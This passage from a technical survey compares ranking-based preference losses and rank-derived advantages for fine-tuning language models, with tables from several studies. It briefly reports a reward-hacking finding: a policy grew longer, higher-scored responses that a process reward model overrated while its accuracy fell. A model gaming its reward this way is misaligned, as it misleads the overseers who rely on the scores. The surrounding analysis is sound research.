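The losses differ most in their effect on B and C. The NDCG loss makes C clearly more likely because C's score is nearly as high as A's, while most losses that use only the order make C less likely.

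### Allowing for errors in the ranking

Wu and colleagues keep the Plackett–Luce loss but assume that part of each ranking's evidence may be wrong. They imagine an adversary who can move a fraction ρ of the probability from the observed ranking to any other, and they minimise the loss in the worst case:

robust loss = (1 − ρ) × loss on the observed ranking + ρ × loss on the worst possible ranking.

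Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking always lists the responses in the reverse of the policy's current order, so it can be found by sorting them, without trying every possible ranking. The extra term pulls the implicit rewards closer together and keeps the policy from favouring any order too strongly. In the earlier example with implicit rewards of 1, 0, 0 and −1, setting ρ to 0.05 shrinks A's weight from +0.47 to +0.35 and D's from −0.50 to −0.43.

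The test used UltraFeedback, with four responses per prompt. It corrupted the training rankings and measured Kendall's tau against clean rankings for other prompts. One kind of corruption swapped the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores, and the other moved a lower-ranked response to first place. The table shows the results with clean labels and with every training ranking corrupted. The robust loss uses ρ = 0.05.

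| Model and training labels | DPO | Plackett–Luce | Robust Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, clean | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, closest neighbours swapped | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, wrong response first | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3-8B, clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Qwen3-8B, closest neighbours swapped | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Qwen3-8B, wrong response first | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

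The robust loss does slightly worse than the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss on clean labels and helps most when the first place in the ranking is always wrong. Even in that condition, it did worse than the ordinary loss on both models when ρ was 0.10, so the choice of ρ matters.

The Plackett–Luce loss is less affected by a wrong first place, possibly because it emphasises the bottom ranks. If each lower response is moved to the top equally often, the average initial gap between A's and D's weights shrinks to 33% of its clean value with all pairs, but to 48% with the Plackett–Luce loss. D is still last in two thirds of the corrupted rankings, and the Plackett–Luce loss gives the last response the weight with the largest magnitude.

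In a second experiment, the policy generated its own responses during training and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained policy's answers with the preferred answers in the data set. With the ordinary loss, the 8-billion-parameter model won 25.0% of comparisons when trained on groups of two responses and 23.8% with groups of four. With the robust correction at a ρ of 0.05, the figures rose to 27.7% and 28.9%. Doubling the number of responses added about one point at most.

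### Does a listwise loss beat a pairwise one?

The closest comparison comes from Haldar and colleagues, who trained three Qwen2.5 models on rankings of five responses from models of different strengths. They kept only prompts for which a reward model's scores clearly separated adjacent responses in the ranking, which left 1,675 prompts for training. They trained with DPO and with the Plackett–Luce loss for the same number of steps. Each DPO batch held ten pairs for every ranking in a listwise batch. Five responses form ten pairs, so DPO probably used every pair from each ranking.

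The test measured whether the trained model gave higher likelihood per token to responses that the reward model ranked higher. The table shows Spearman's correlation (from −1 to 1) between the likelihood ranking and the reward model's ranking, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
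| Plackett–Luce | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

The Plackett–Luce loss improved on DPO by 0.005 to 0.014, though the difference on the middle model is within the margin of error. The theory predicts a small gain, since a pairwise loss on rankings of five already has an efficiency of about 0.92. The f-RPO losses gained far more. Their initial weights are almost the same as those of the Plackett–Luce loss, so the improvement probably comes from how the weights change during training rather than from how the loss treats the ranks.

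Haldar and colleagues also measured how often each trained model's answers beat those of its untrained base model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the model trained with the Plackett–Luce loss won 48.6% of comparisons, no better than the base model, and the model trained with f-RPO with total variation won 55.3%. They did not include pairwise DPO in this test, so the results don't show whether listwise training produces better answers than training on pairs.

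Tang and Feng do compare the quality of answers. They sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, ranked them with a reward model and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their main DPO baseline used only the best and worst responses. The other used every pair implied by knowing which responses ranked first and second, which gives seven pairs from five responses. The table shows win rates against older GPT-4 models, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult technical prompts.

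| Loss | Responses used | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 2 | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
| DPO, seven pairs | 5 | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 |
| Plackett–Luce, best only | 5 | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 |
| Plackett–Luce, top two | 5 | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Mallows-RMJ, best against worst | 2 | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two | 5 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |

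The Mallows loss on the top two raised the raw win rate by 12.8 points over DPO with one pair. Using the Mallows loss on only the same two responses as DPO gave 8.5 of those points, so most of the gain came from changing the loss rather than from the longer ranking. After correction for length, the total gain was only 0.7 points, which suggests that much of the raw improvement came from longer answers.

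The result also depends on the judge. When GPT-5-mini judged Arena-Hard, DPO with one pair scored 25.9% and the Mallows loss on the top two scored 25.8%. Results on other models were also mixed, with the Mallows loss raising the length-corrected win rate from 23.3% to 29.6% on Mistral-7B-Instruct but lowering it from 58.0% to 55.6% on Gemma-2-9B-it.

Tang and Feng's experiment shows that treating pairs as separate examples can be harmful, but it doesn't show that a pairwise loss is worse when the pairs stay together. On every measure in the table, DPO with seven pairs scored 6 to 9 points lower than the Plackett–Luce loss on the top two, although both use the same information. But it also scored lower than DPO with a single pair, contrary to most other experiments on extra pairs. The training times suggest a reason. DPO took 1.5 hours with one pair and 11.5 hours with seven, while the listwise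 losses took 3.5 hours. The seven-pair run evidently processed the pairs as separate examples, so it trained on the same responses repeatedly, which is what made InstructGPT's reward model overfit.

They also varied how much of the ranking the Mallows loss used. Using the top one, two, three and four of five responses gave length-corrected win rates of 39.2%, 42.0%, 41.1% and 39.9%. The decline after two fits their suggestion that the lower ranks add noise, although the Arena-Hard scores barely changed.

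In the clean-label experiments of Wu and colleagues, the Plackett–Luce loss beat DPO on the larger model, with a tau of 0.362 against 0.316, but was slightly worse on the smaller one. The main text describes the DPO baseline as training on chosen and rejected responses, which could mean one pair per prompt or all six.

Zhao and colleagues also tried other losses in their experiment with eight responses per prompt. The table sets the win rates for the larger model, Mistral-7B, beside the two DPO results given earlier:

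| Loss | Preference model as judge (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 85.3 | 82.8 |
| DPO, best against each other response | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| LambdaRank | 85.1 | 86.1 |
| Plackett–Luce | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| NDCG | 85.0 | 87.5 |

The Plackett–Luce loss has no clear advantage over all-pairs DPO. On AlpacaEval, the NDCG loss scores 4.7 points higher than all-pairs DPO, but only 0.8 points higher than DPO that pairs the best response with each of the others, which is less than the standard error of about 1.2 points. The LambdaRank and NDCG losses also use the reward model's scores, so a lead over DPO could come from this extra information rather than the listwise form.

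These experiments give good reason to use more than two responses, but little reason to prefer the Plackett–Luce loss to all-pairs DPO when both use the same responses and the pairs from each ranking are kept together. The larger gains come from losses that also change how the weights depend on the policy, such as f-RPO, or from losses that use scores.

### Near-duplicate responses

The Plackett–Luce model assumes that the odds of picking one response over another stay the same whatever else is in the group. Economists call this assumption the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The assumption fails when some responses are near-copies of each other, which is likely when one policy generates the whole group.

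Suppose that half the judges prefer a short answer, S, and half prefer a detailed one, T, so the odds of S against T are 1. The policy then produces a third answer, T′, which differs from T by a few words. Judges who like short answers still pick S, and the others split evenly between T and T′. S is still first 50% of the time, but T is now first only 25% of the time. The odds of S against T as the first choice have risen from 1 to 2, although the judges' preferences between short and detailed answers have not changed.

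Different losses fit different strengths to these judges' rankings. The loss on the best response alone gives S twice the strength of T, because S is ranked first twice as often. The Plackett–Luce loss uses the full rankings, where S is also last half the time, and puts more emphasis on those last places. Its best fit gives S 0.78 times T's strength. All-pairs DPO treats S and T as equal because each is ranked above the other equally often.

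Fitting the policy magnifies these errors. With β at 0.1, the loss on the best response alone would multiply the reference policy's ratio of S's probability to T's by 1,024. The full Plackett–Luce loss would divide that ratio by about 12, and all-pairs DPO would leave it unchanged.

De Vries and colleagues state the independence assumption and note that their method would need changes where preferences do not form a consistent order. The Mallows-RMJ model doesn't make this assumption, but it still can't represent two responses as near-copies. Tang and Feng mention the nested logit model, another choice model from economics, in which the random errors of similar options can be correlated. Their framework could in principle accommodate it, but they tested only the Plackett–Luce and Mallows losses.

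## Assigning an advantage to each rank

DPO and the listwise losses train the policy through a formula for the probability of a ranking. A rank-based advantage doesn't require such a formula, because it only replaces the z-score in GRPO.

The trainer samples K responses to a prompt from the current policy, ranks them and gives each one the fixed number for its rank. If these numbers don't average zero, the trainer subtracts their mean, and often also divides by their standard deviation. The result is each response's advantage. After updating the policy, the trainer samples new responses from it and ranks those.

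### From ranks to numbers

Choi and colleagues call their version Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO). The response at rank i, where 1 is the best, gets

advantage = 2 − (i − 1) × 4/(K − 1).

For four responses, this gives evenly spaced advantages of +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2, from best to worst. The limits of ±2 correspond to two standard deviations of a standardised score. Niu and colleagues space scores linearly from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst, and Wang and colleagues give 0.1 for each win. Both then normalise the scores as in GRPO.

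In a strict ranking, all three maps fall in equal steps from one rank to the next. They differ only in starting point and step size, and the trainer removes these differences when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. For a group of four, all three maps then give +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. GOPO skips this normalisation, so its advantages are 1.49 times as large but in the same proportions.

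Other maps are curved, such as normal scores from statistics, which give each rank the average value it would have in a sample from a bell curve. Normal scores hardly differ from equal steps with four responses, but with 64, the best response gets about 2.4 after normalisation, compared with 1.7 under equal steps.

Most experience with curved maps comes from evolution strategies, which search for good solutions by sampling candidates from a probability distribution, ranking them and shifting the distribution towards the better ones. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) computes its update as a sum of rank-based utilities times log-probability gradients, which is the policy gradient with a rank-based advantage. Its utility for rank i is

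max(0, ln(K/2 + 1) − ln i), divided by the sum of these values over all ranks, minus 1/K.

A related method, CMA-ES, starts from the simpler weight ln((K + 1)/2) − ln i. According to *Diagonal Acceleration for Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategies* (2019), the positive half of these weights approximates the theoretically best weights, which are the normal scores for a simple bowl-shaped objective in many dimensions. CMA-ES uses only the positive weights to move the centre of its distribution, and uses the negative weights only to adjust the distribution's shape. *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) also offers equal weights for the whole better half, and the same weights with a negative sign for the worse half.

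The table applies these maps to the running example. Its last row gives the z-score advantages for comparison.

| Map | Values for A, B, C, D | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| GOPO | +2, +0.67, −0.67, −2 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Win count | 3, 2, 1, 0 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Line from 1 to 0 | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Normal scores | +1.03, +0.30, −0.30, −1.03 | +1.36, +0.39, −0.39, −1.36 |
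| CMA-ES formula | +0.92, +0.22, −0.18, −0.47 | +1.53, +0.19, −0.58, −1.14 |
| Natural evolution strategies | +0.48, +0.02, −0.25, −0.25 | +1.61, +0.07, −0.84, −0.84 |
| Equal halves | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Scores, no ranking | 3.1, 3.0, 2.9, −1.0 | +0.63, +0.58, +0.52, −1.73 |

### What equal steps optimise

In terms of a response's wins and losses within the group, GOPO's formula becomes

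advantage = 2 × (wins − losses)/(K − 1).

The other responses in the group are random samples from the current policy, so a response's average advantage over many groups is twice the difference between the chance that it beats another sample and the chance that it loses.

Suppose response C beats 40% of the policy's responses and loses to 60%. Its expected advantage is 2 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.4. In any one group of four, it gets one of four fixed values: +2 in 6% of groups, +0.67 in 29%, −0.67 in 43% and −2 in 22%. The average across groups is −0.4.

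An update with these advantages raises the probability that a response from the new policy beats one from the old policy. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011), which sets out a general theory of rank-based updates, explains why the opponent, the old policy, must stay fixed during the update. If both responses came from the new policy, each would win half the time however good the policy was, so the gradient would be zero. After the update, the new policy becomes the opponent for the next one.

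With scores and no division by the standard deviation, GRPO instead raises the average score. The two aims can conflict if the policy can choose a type of answer but not its exact quality. Suppose cautious answers always score 2.0, while ambitious answers score 3.0 in 60% of cases and −1.0 in the rest. Ambitious answers average only 1.4, so the average score favours cautious ones. But an ambitious answer beats a cautious one 60% of the time, so equal steps between ranks favour ambitious answers. The average is the better guide if a score of −1.0 means a harmful answer, but the win probability is better if that score is a reward model error, because a few extreme values can dominate an average.

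### Invariance to rescaling

Any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the ranks, and therefore the advantages, unchanged. The tutorial *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016) lists this invariance among the method's important properties. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) describes rank-based weights and z-scores as alternatives and attributes the invariance to the ranks. Z-scores stay the same only if the change adds a constant to every score or multiplies them all by a positive number.

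For example, replacing each score in the running example with its exponential gives 22.2, 20.1, 18.2 and 0.4. The z-score advantages become +0.81, +0.56, +0.34 and −1.71, which quadruples A's lead over C. GOPO's advantages don't change, because the responses and their order are the same.

Assigning advantages by rank is useful because training a reward model doesn't fix the spacing of its scores. Niu and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, so training keeps pushing scores apart even when they are already in the right order. Two reward models can agree on every ranking and still space the responses differently. The spacing can also vary from prompt to prompt, but this doesn't affect the ranks because the trainer ranks each group separately.

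Ranks do not protect against errors in the order, however, and they give errors between close responses a larger effect. If noise puts B just ahead of A, the two swap advantages. With GOPO, each advantage changes by 1.33, compared with about 0.06 for the z-score.

### What curved maps favour

*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* describes a response's quality by its quantile, the chance that the current policy samples a better one. In a large group, any map from rank to advantage is a function of this quantile, and the function's shape determines what the update improves. For example, giving equal weight to the better half of the responses and zero to the rest improves the median score. The proof assumes unlimited samples, infinitely small steps and a natural gradient, which corrects for how the model's parameters represent the distribution. GRPO doesn't compute a natural gradient.

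At the extreme, a map can reward only the best response in the group. If a response beats another sample with probability p, it comes first in a group of K with probability p^(K−1). The update then raises the chance that a new response beats all of K − 1 old ones. After centring, a response's average advantage is positive only if p^(K−1) is above 1/K. This means it has to beat 63% of the policy's responses when K = 4, 74% when K = 8, and 94% when K = 64. If advantages are equally spaced across ranks, the threshold is 50% for any group size. The utilities from *Natural Evolution Strategies* lie in between, with a threshold of 57% when K = 4.

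Top-heavy maps suit systems that sample several answers and keep the best, because such systems benefit from a policy that is occasionally excellent. For a chatbot that shows users a single answer, reliability may matter more. Top-heavy maps also depend more on the judge ranking the best response first, and the reward model has often overrated the response with the highest score.

They also have the same problem with near-duplicates as the loss on the best response alone. In the earlier example, rewarding only the best response would make the short answer S more likely, whereas equal steps give all three answers an average advantage of zero.

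Evidence from evolution strategies on the best shape is mixed. *Natural Evolution Strategies* reports that the choice was not crucial as long as the utilities followed the ranks, and that even a straight line would be adequate. But *Stein Variational Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites work showing that carefully tuning the weights substantially improves CMA-ES on some classes of problem. According to *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, if a rule gives equal weight to a top share of the samples, the most efficient share on a simple bowl-shaped function is about 27%, or less if there are more samples than dimensions.

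*Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods* (2019) makes the shape adjustable by replacing K/2 in the utility formula with K/ν. At ν = 2, the bottom half of the group all get the same value. In a group of four, raising ν to 4 gives only the best response a higher value than the rest. A trainer could also tune ν for a language model. However, these studies sampled either points in a search space or a model's parameters, so their results may not carry over to sampled text.

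### Ties

Coarse grades and right-or-wrong checks often give several responses the same score. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) gives tied responses the average of the ranks they occupy. If A, B and C tie ahead of D, they occupy ranks 1 to 3, so each has a rank of 2 and a GOPO advantage of +0.67, while D gets −2. If all four tie, each has a rank of 2.5 and an advantage of zero.

A program that breaks ties arbitrarily would instead give four equally good responses advantages of +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2 in random order. These advantages cancel out over many groups, but each is as large as one from a real ranking. Fully tied groups can be very common. When Niu and colleagues trained with right-or-wrong rewards, more than 60% of groups were entirely right or entirely wrong late in training.

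Arbitrary tie-breaking may not be random, because many sorting programs keep tied items in their original order. If the trainer stores responses as they finish, shorter ones come first and rank higher in ties, so the policy would learn to write shorter answers even when they are no better.

One experiment suggests that random order within ties can be harmless. Niu and colleagues ranked correct answers above incorrect ones and shuffled the order within each class. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 37.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.3% for ordinary GRPO and 38.0% when a ranking model ordered the answers within each class. But their method also keeps the advantage of a correct answer from falling below −0.001 and that of an incorrect answer from rising above +0.001. If these limits were active in the experiment, they would have blocked most of the harmful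 random updates, and in groups where every answer was correct, the remaining updates would all have reinforced correct answers.

Ties also end the equivalence between GOPO and normalised win counts. If seven of eight responses tie and the eighth loses to all of them, GOPO with averaged ranks gives the loser −2, the same as in a strict ranking. The loser's normalised win count falls from −1.53 in a strict ranking to −2.65, because the ties reduce the standard deviation of the win counts.

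For curved maps, the trainer should handle ties by averaging the weights of the tied places, as *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* does, rather than averaging the ranks. If A and B tie for first place under the utilities from *Natural Evolution Strategies*, each gets 0.25, the average of the first-place weight of 0.48 and the second-place weight of 0.02. Putting their average rank of 1.5 into the formula gives each only 0.21, and the four weights no longer add up to zero.

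### Group size and merged rankings

A response's expected GOPO advantage doesn't depend on the size of the group, because each extra response only adds another sample of the same comparison. Larger groups reduce the noise, though. A response of median quality should get an advantage of zero, but in a group of two it gets +2 or −2. In a group of 64, its advantage is typically about 0.25 away from zero.

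Niu and colleagues compared their ranking method with GRPO, averaging accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks. With groups of four answers, the ranking method scored 54.5% and GRPO 54.1%; with groups of eight, they scored 55.3% and 54.3%; with groups of 16, both scored 55.4%. They attribute GRPO's improvement as groups grew to fewer groups in which every answer gets the same reward. This suggests that much of the benefit of ranking in their experiments came from separating answers that a right-or-wrong check leaves tied.

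Their ranking model takes four responses at a time, so a group of eight produces two ranked lists. They merge the lists by sorting the responses first by correctness, then by approximate length, and finally by rank within each list. If the responses tie on correctness and approximate length, the two ranked first in their lists share the top two places, the two ranked second share the next two, and so on.

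Suppose the second list contains E, F, G and H, with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 and −2.0. The table compares GOPO's advantages under a single ranking of all eight with those from the merged lists.

| Response | Score | Rank in its list | Advantage, one ranking | Advantage, merged lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 1 | +2.00 | +1.71 |
| B | 3.0 | 2 | +1.43 | +0.57 |
| C | 2.9 | 3 | +0.86 | −0.57 |
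| D | −1.0 | 4 | −1.43 | −1.71 |
| E | 2.0 | 1 | +0.29 | +1.71 |
| F | 1.0 | 2 | −0.29 | +0.57 |
| G | 0.0 | 3 | −0.86 | −0.57 |
| H | −2.0 | 4 | −2.00 | −1.71 |

Training on the merged ranking makes F more likely and C less likely, although C is much better. Two lists of four contain only 12 of the group's 28 pairs, and there is no evidence about the other 16.

If the trainer assigns responses to lists at random, these errors add noise but not bias. Each response is compared with three random samples from the policy instead of seven, so its expected advantage is 6/7 of its value under a full ranking, and the proportions between responses stay the same on average. But if the trainer fills the lists in the order that responses finish, short answers are compared mainly with other short answers, and every group loses the comparison between short and long ones.

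### A pairwise method without the logistic factor

GOPO never splits a ranking into pairs, but its advantages are the same as if it had. Even GRPO's centred scores are sums over pairs, as Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, show:

score of response i − group mean = (1/K) × the sum of its score differences from all the others.

C trails A by 0.2 and B by 0.1, and leads D by 3.9. These differences add up to 3.6, and dividing by four gives +0.9, which is C's score minus the mean. If we keep only the sign of each difference, C gets −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. This is C's initial weight in all-pairs DPO, and multiplying it by two thirds gives C's GOPO advantage. Using ranks instead of scores therefore reverses the direction of the update on C, because its large lead over D no longer counts for more than its small deficits to A and B.

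Lee and colleagues instead give each score an error range and reduce the weight of pairs whose ranges are wide. In their illustration, this changes one response's advantage from −0.007 to +0.003 without changing any of the scores.

GOPO lacks DPO's factor s, which weakens the update on a pair that the policy already orders correctly. GOPO's updates are still limited, because poor responses become rarer in new samples and the penalty for moving away from the reference policy grows.

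The balance is easiest to see when the policy can produce only two responses. Let P be the probability that the judge prefers the better one, and count two copies of the same response as a tie. The better response's expected advantage always exceeds the other's by 2(2P − 1). GOPO therefore settles when the difference between their log-ratios is 2(2P − 1)/β, whereas DPO settles when that difference is the utility gap divided by β. The table compares the two results for a Bradley–Terry judge, whose verdicts vary, and for a reward model whose scores always give the same order.

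| Pair | Utility gap | DPO, varying verdicts | GOPO, varying verdicts | GOPO, fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.10/β | 0.10/β | 2/β |
| A and D | 4.1 | 4.10/β | 1.93/β | 2/β |

When the verdicts vary, GOPO still learns that A is only slightly better than B, because B often wins. It separates A from D less than DPO does, because a win probability can't exceed 1. When the order is fixed, GOPO separates both pairs equally, and DPO without early stopping would keep separating them without limit. Sorting reward-model scores therefore loses information about the size of the gaps, which repeated noisy judgements would have preserved.

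## Variance and strength of the training signal

A rank-based advantage has the same expected value in a group of two as in a group of 64, but is much noisier in the small group. Ranks and z-scores also differ in size, so replacing one with the other changes both the strength of the update and the information in it, as happens in the best-known experiment in favour of ranks.

### What several opponents average out

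Suppose a response beats 70% of the policy's other samples, with each win scored as +1 and each loss as −1. With one opponent, the signal has a mean of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and a variance of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and its sign is wrong 30% of the time. In a group of eight, the response meets seven opponents. The average of the seven results still has a mean of 0.4, but its variance falls to 0.84/7 = 0.12, and its sign is wrong only 13% of the time.

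This assumes that the opponents are independent samples from the policy and that the judge decides each comparison independently. Sorting by score breaks the second assumption, because the reward model scores each response only once and any error in that score affects all seven comparisons. If scoring errors are as large as the real differences in quality, a median response that the model overrates by one standard deviation beats 76% of its opponents. Adding opponents makes this win rate more precise but does not correct the scoring error.

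Subtracting the group mean removes little of the random error in a response's score. The derivation in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) implies that 1 − 1/K of the error's variance remains in a group of K responses, or seven eighths in a group of eight. If the errors have the same standard deviation as the responses' true quality, a response in a group of eight whose true quality is one standard deviation from the mean gets an advantage with the wrong sign 14% of the time. This rises to 39% for a response a quarter of a standard deviation from the mean.

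A consistent bias doesn't average out, because every group repeats the same error. Pronesti and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with GRPO, adding a reward for correct answers to the score of a process reward model, which grades the steps of a solution. When they trained for three times as long, the mean process score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and the responses became 2.4 times as long, but accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%. The policy had learned to write responses that the process reward model overrates.

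Averaging also has diminishing returns. Wang and colleagues varied how many anchor responses each new response had to beat. Eight or 16 anchors brought a substantial gain, but with 256 the results levelled off or became slightly worse. If the variance is proportional to 1/n, going from one opponent to eight removes 88% of it, and going from eight to 256 removes only another 12% of the original variance. Wang and colleagues suspect that very large sets of anchors also contain many similar responses.

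### GOPO against GRPO

Choi and colleagues compared GOPO's evenly spaced advantages with GRPO's z-scores on three tasks. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarise posts, hold a conversation and follow instructions. Each training step used 128 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. Reward models scored the responses, and the two methods differed only in how they turned the scores into advantages.

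For summaries and chat, GPT-5 compared answers from the two policies after the same number of training steps. It picked a winner on each of five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and the answer that won the most criteria won the comparison. The table summarises GOPO's win rates over all checkpoints and three sampling temperatures.

| Model and task | Lowest (%) | Average (%) | Highest (%) |
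|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, summaries | 51 | 55 | 62 |
| 1.7 billion, chat | 47 | 51 | 57 |
| 4 billion, summaries | 46 | 53 | 60 |
| 4 billion, chat | 47 | 53 | 60 |
| 8 billion, summaries | 52 | 57 | 61 |
| 8 billion, chat | 46 | 53 | 59 |

GOPO won more often than it lost in every row, by a small margin on chat and a larger one on most summaries. Of Choi and colleagues' 168 win rates, 22 are below 50%, although they write that the final GOPO policy is guaranteed to tie or win whenever training stops. On instruction following, where a program checks requirements such as avoiding commas, GOPO's best checkpoint for the smallest model scored higher than GRPO's and came earlier in training.

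GOPO also raised the reward faster than GRPO. On summaries, it reached GRPO's final validation reward after 100 of 200 steps with the largest model and after 250 of 500 with the smallest. On chat, it took 125 of 200 steps with the largest model and 175 of 250 with the middle one. The validation reward is the average score on held-out prompts, computed with the same reward model used in training.

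Choi and colleagues then compared these early GOPO checkpoints with the final GRPO policies. GPT-5 rated GOPO's answers better in 50% to 53% of cases, so policies with the same reward were about equally good, as we would expect if GOPO mostly changes the policy in the same way as GRPO, but faster.

### Gradient noise and the size of the advantages

Choi and colleagues explain the speed with a theorem about gradient noise. Leave out the penalty and the cap, and write Xᵢ for the gradient that response i contributes. The update from one prompt is then the average of AᵢXᵢ over the group, where Aᵢ is the advantage. Suppose that, once the advantages are known, the random parts of different responses' gradients are uncorrelated and have the same average squared length v. When we square the random part of the update, the products of different responses average zero, which leaves

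noise = (v/K) × (mean of Aᵢ² over the group).

For z-scores, the mean squared advantage is always 1, because dividing by the standard deviation makes it so. For GOPO with four responses, it is (4 + 0.44 + 0.44 + 4)/4 = 2.22. The general formula is

4(K + 1) / [3(K − 1)].

| Group size | GOPO's noise relative to GRPO's | GOPO's typical advantage relative to GRPO's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
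| 4 | 2.22 | 1.49 |
| 8 | 1.71 | 1.31 |
| 16 | 1.51 | 1.23 |
| 64 | 1.38 | 1.17 |

GOPO's excess noise comes entirely from the scale of its advantages. In a group of two, GRPO gives the better response +1 and the other −1, while GOPO gives them +2 and −2. Both methods use the same information, but by the theorem GOPO has four times the noise. Dividing GOPO's advantages by the figure in the last column gives them a mean square of 1 and removes the difference in noise at every group size.

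Multiplying all advantages by a constant multiplies both the expected update and the random variation around it by that constant. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether ranks give a cleaner signal than z-scores.

The ratio depends on whether the program divides by K or K − 1 when it computes the standard deviation. Pronesti and colleagues note that dividing by K − 1 gives the z-scores a mean square of only (K − 1)/K. For eight responses, this raises the ratio from 1.71 to 1.96. Choi and colleagues use one convention in the theorem and the other in their worked illustration.

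The theorem also shows how much extra opponents reduce noise. If a trainer splits eight responses into four pairs and gives each winner +1 and each loser −1, the mean squared advantage is 1. If each response instead gets its average result against all seven others, the mean square falls to 0.43 and the expected update stays the same. The noise of the whole update therefore falls by 57%. This is less than the 86% reduction in the variance of a single response's signal, because the trainer still has only eight responses. Even with unlimited opponents, a third of the original noise would remain.

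For large groups, Choi and colleagues also prove that the length of GOPO's gradient has a fixed limit, because its advantages never exceed 2. GRPO uses z-scores as advantages, and the largest z-score tends to grow with the size of the group. If one of 64 answers is correct and the rest are wrong, GRPO gives the correct one an advantage of 7.9.

Pronesti and colleagues measured gradients during training for their method G3PO, which ranks correct answers above incorrect ones and uses process scores to order the answers within each class. Its advantages lie within the same limits as GOPO's. G3PO's median gradient norm was slightly larger than GRPO's (0.27 against 0.22), but its gradient norm never exceeded twice the median. GRPO's did so on 7% of steps and once reached almost five times its median. GRPO was trained only on correctness, so G3PO's finer process scores may explain part of the difference.

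### Drift from the reference policy

The size of the advantages also affects how much the penalty for moving away from the reference policy counts relative to the reward. Multiplying every advantage by 1.31 while keeping β the same reduces the penalty's relative weight to 76% of its previous value. With eight responses, GOPO therefore trains under a relatively weaker penalty than GRPO at the same β.

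Larger gradients also make each step longer. For small steps, the KL divergence from the previous policy grows with the square of the step length, so a step 1.31 times as long produces 1.71 times the divergence. Choi and colleagues also link larger gradients to greater divergence, and report that GOPO's divergence from the reference policy rises steeply. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, which cancels most of the difference in step length but doesn't restore the balance between reward and penalty.

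Choi and colleagues use a KL budget only to decide how long to train the larger models. They measure how far the 1.7-billion-parameter GOPO policy has moved after 500 steps, then stop a larger model's training once its GOPO policy has moved as far. They compare GOPO with GRPO at equal numbers of steps, not at equal divergence, and they don't rescale GOPO's advantages to match GRPO's.

Pronesti and colleagues report final divergences of 0.018 for GRPO and 0.024 for GOPO on mathematics. In those runs, GRPO learned from correctness and GOPO from process scores, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

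A fair test would give both methods the same scores, scale the ranks to unit variance, and tune β and the learning rate separately for each. It would compare the policies at equal divergence from the reference, with several runs per method and a judge other than the training reward model. A control that needs less compute would be to run GRPO with its advantages multiplied by 1.31. If that run is as fast as GOPO, GOPO's speed comes from the larger scale of its advantages. I doubt so small a factor would halve the number of steps by itself, so the ranks may well contribute too.

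### One score far from the rest

Even at the same scale, ranks and z-scores distribute the training signal differently within a group. Suppose that in the running example the reward model gives D a score of −1.0 instead of the correct 2.95. The table compares the advantages before and after this mistake, with ranks scaled to unit variance.

| Advantage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-score, correct scores | +1.52 | +0.17 | −1.18 | −0.51 |
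| z-score, D misread | +0.63 | +0.58 | +0.52 | −1.73 |
| Rank, correct scores | +1.34 | +0.45 | −1.34 | −0.45 |
| Rank, D misread | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

With z-scores, the mistake almost erases the differences between A, B and C, and it makes C's advantage positive even though C is really the worst of the four. With ranks, A and B keep their advantages and C's stays negative. D is penalised under both methods because it comes last either way.

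Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. If the reward model gives D a score of 12, the z-scores push A, B and C down by 0.55 to 0.60 and push D up by 1.73. Ranks still push A up by 0.45, but they push D up the most, by 1.34. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on reward models for translation, points out that any error in the order pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

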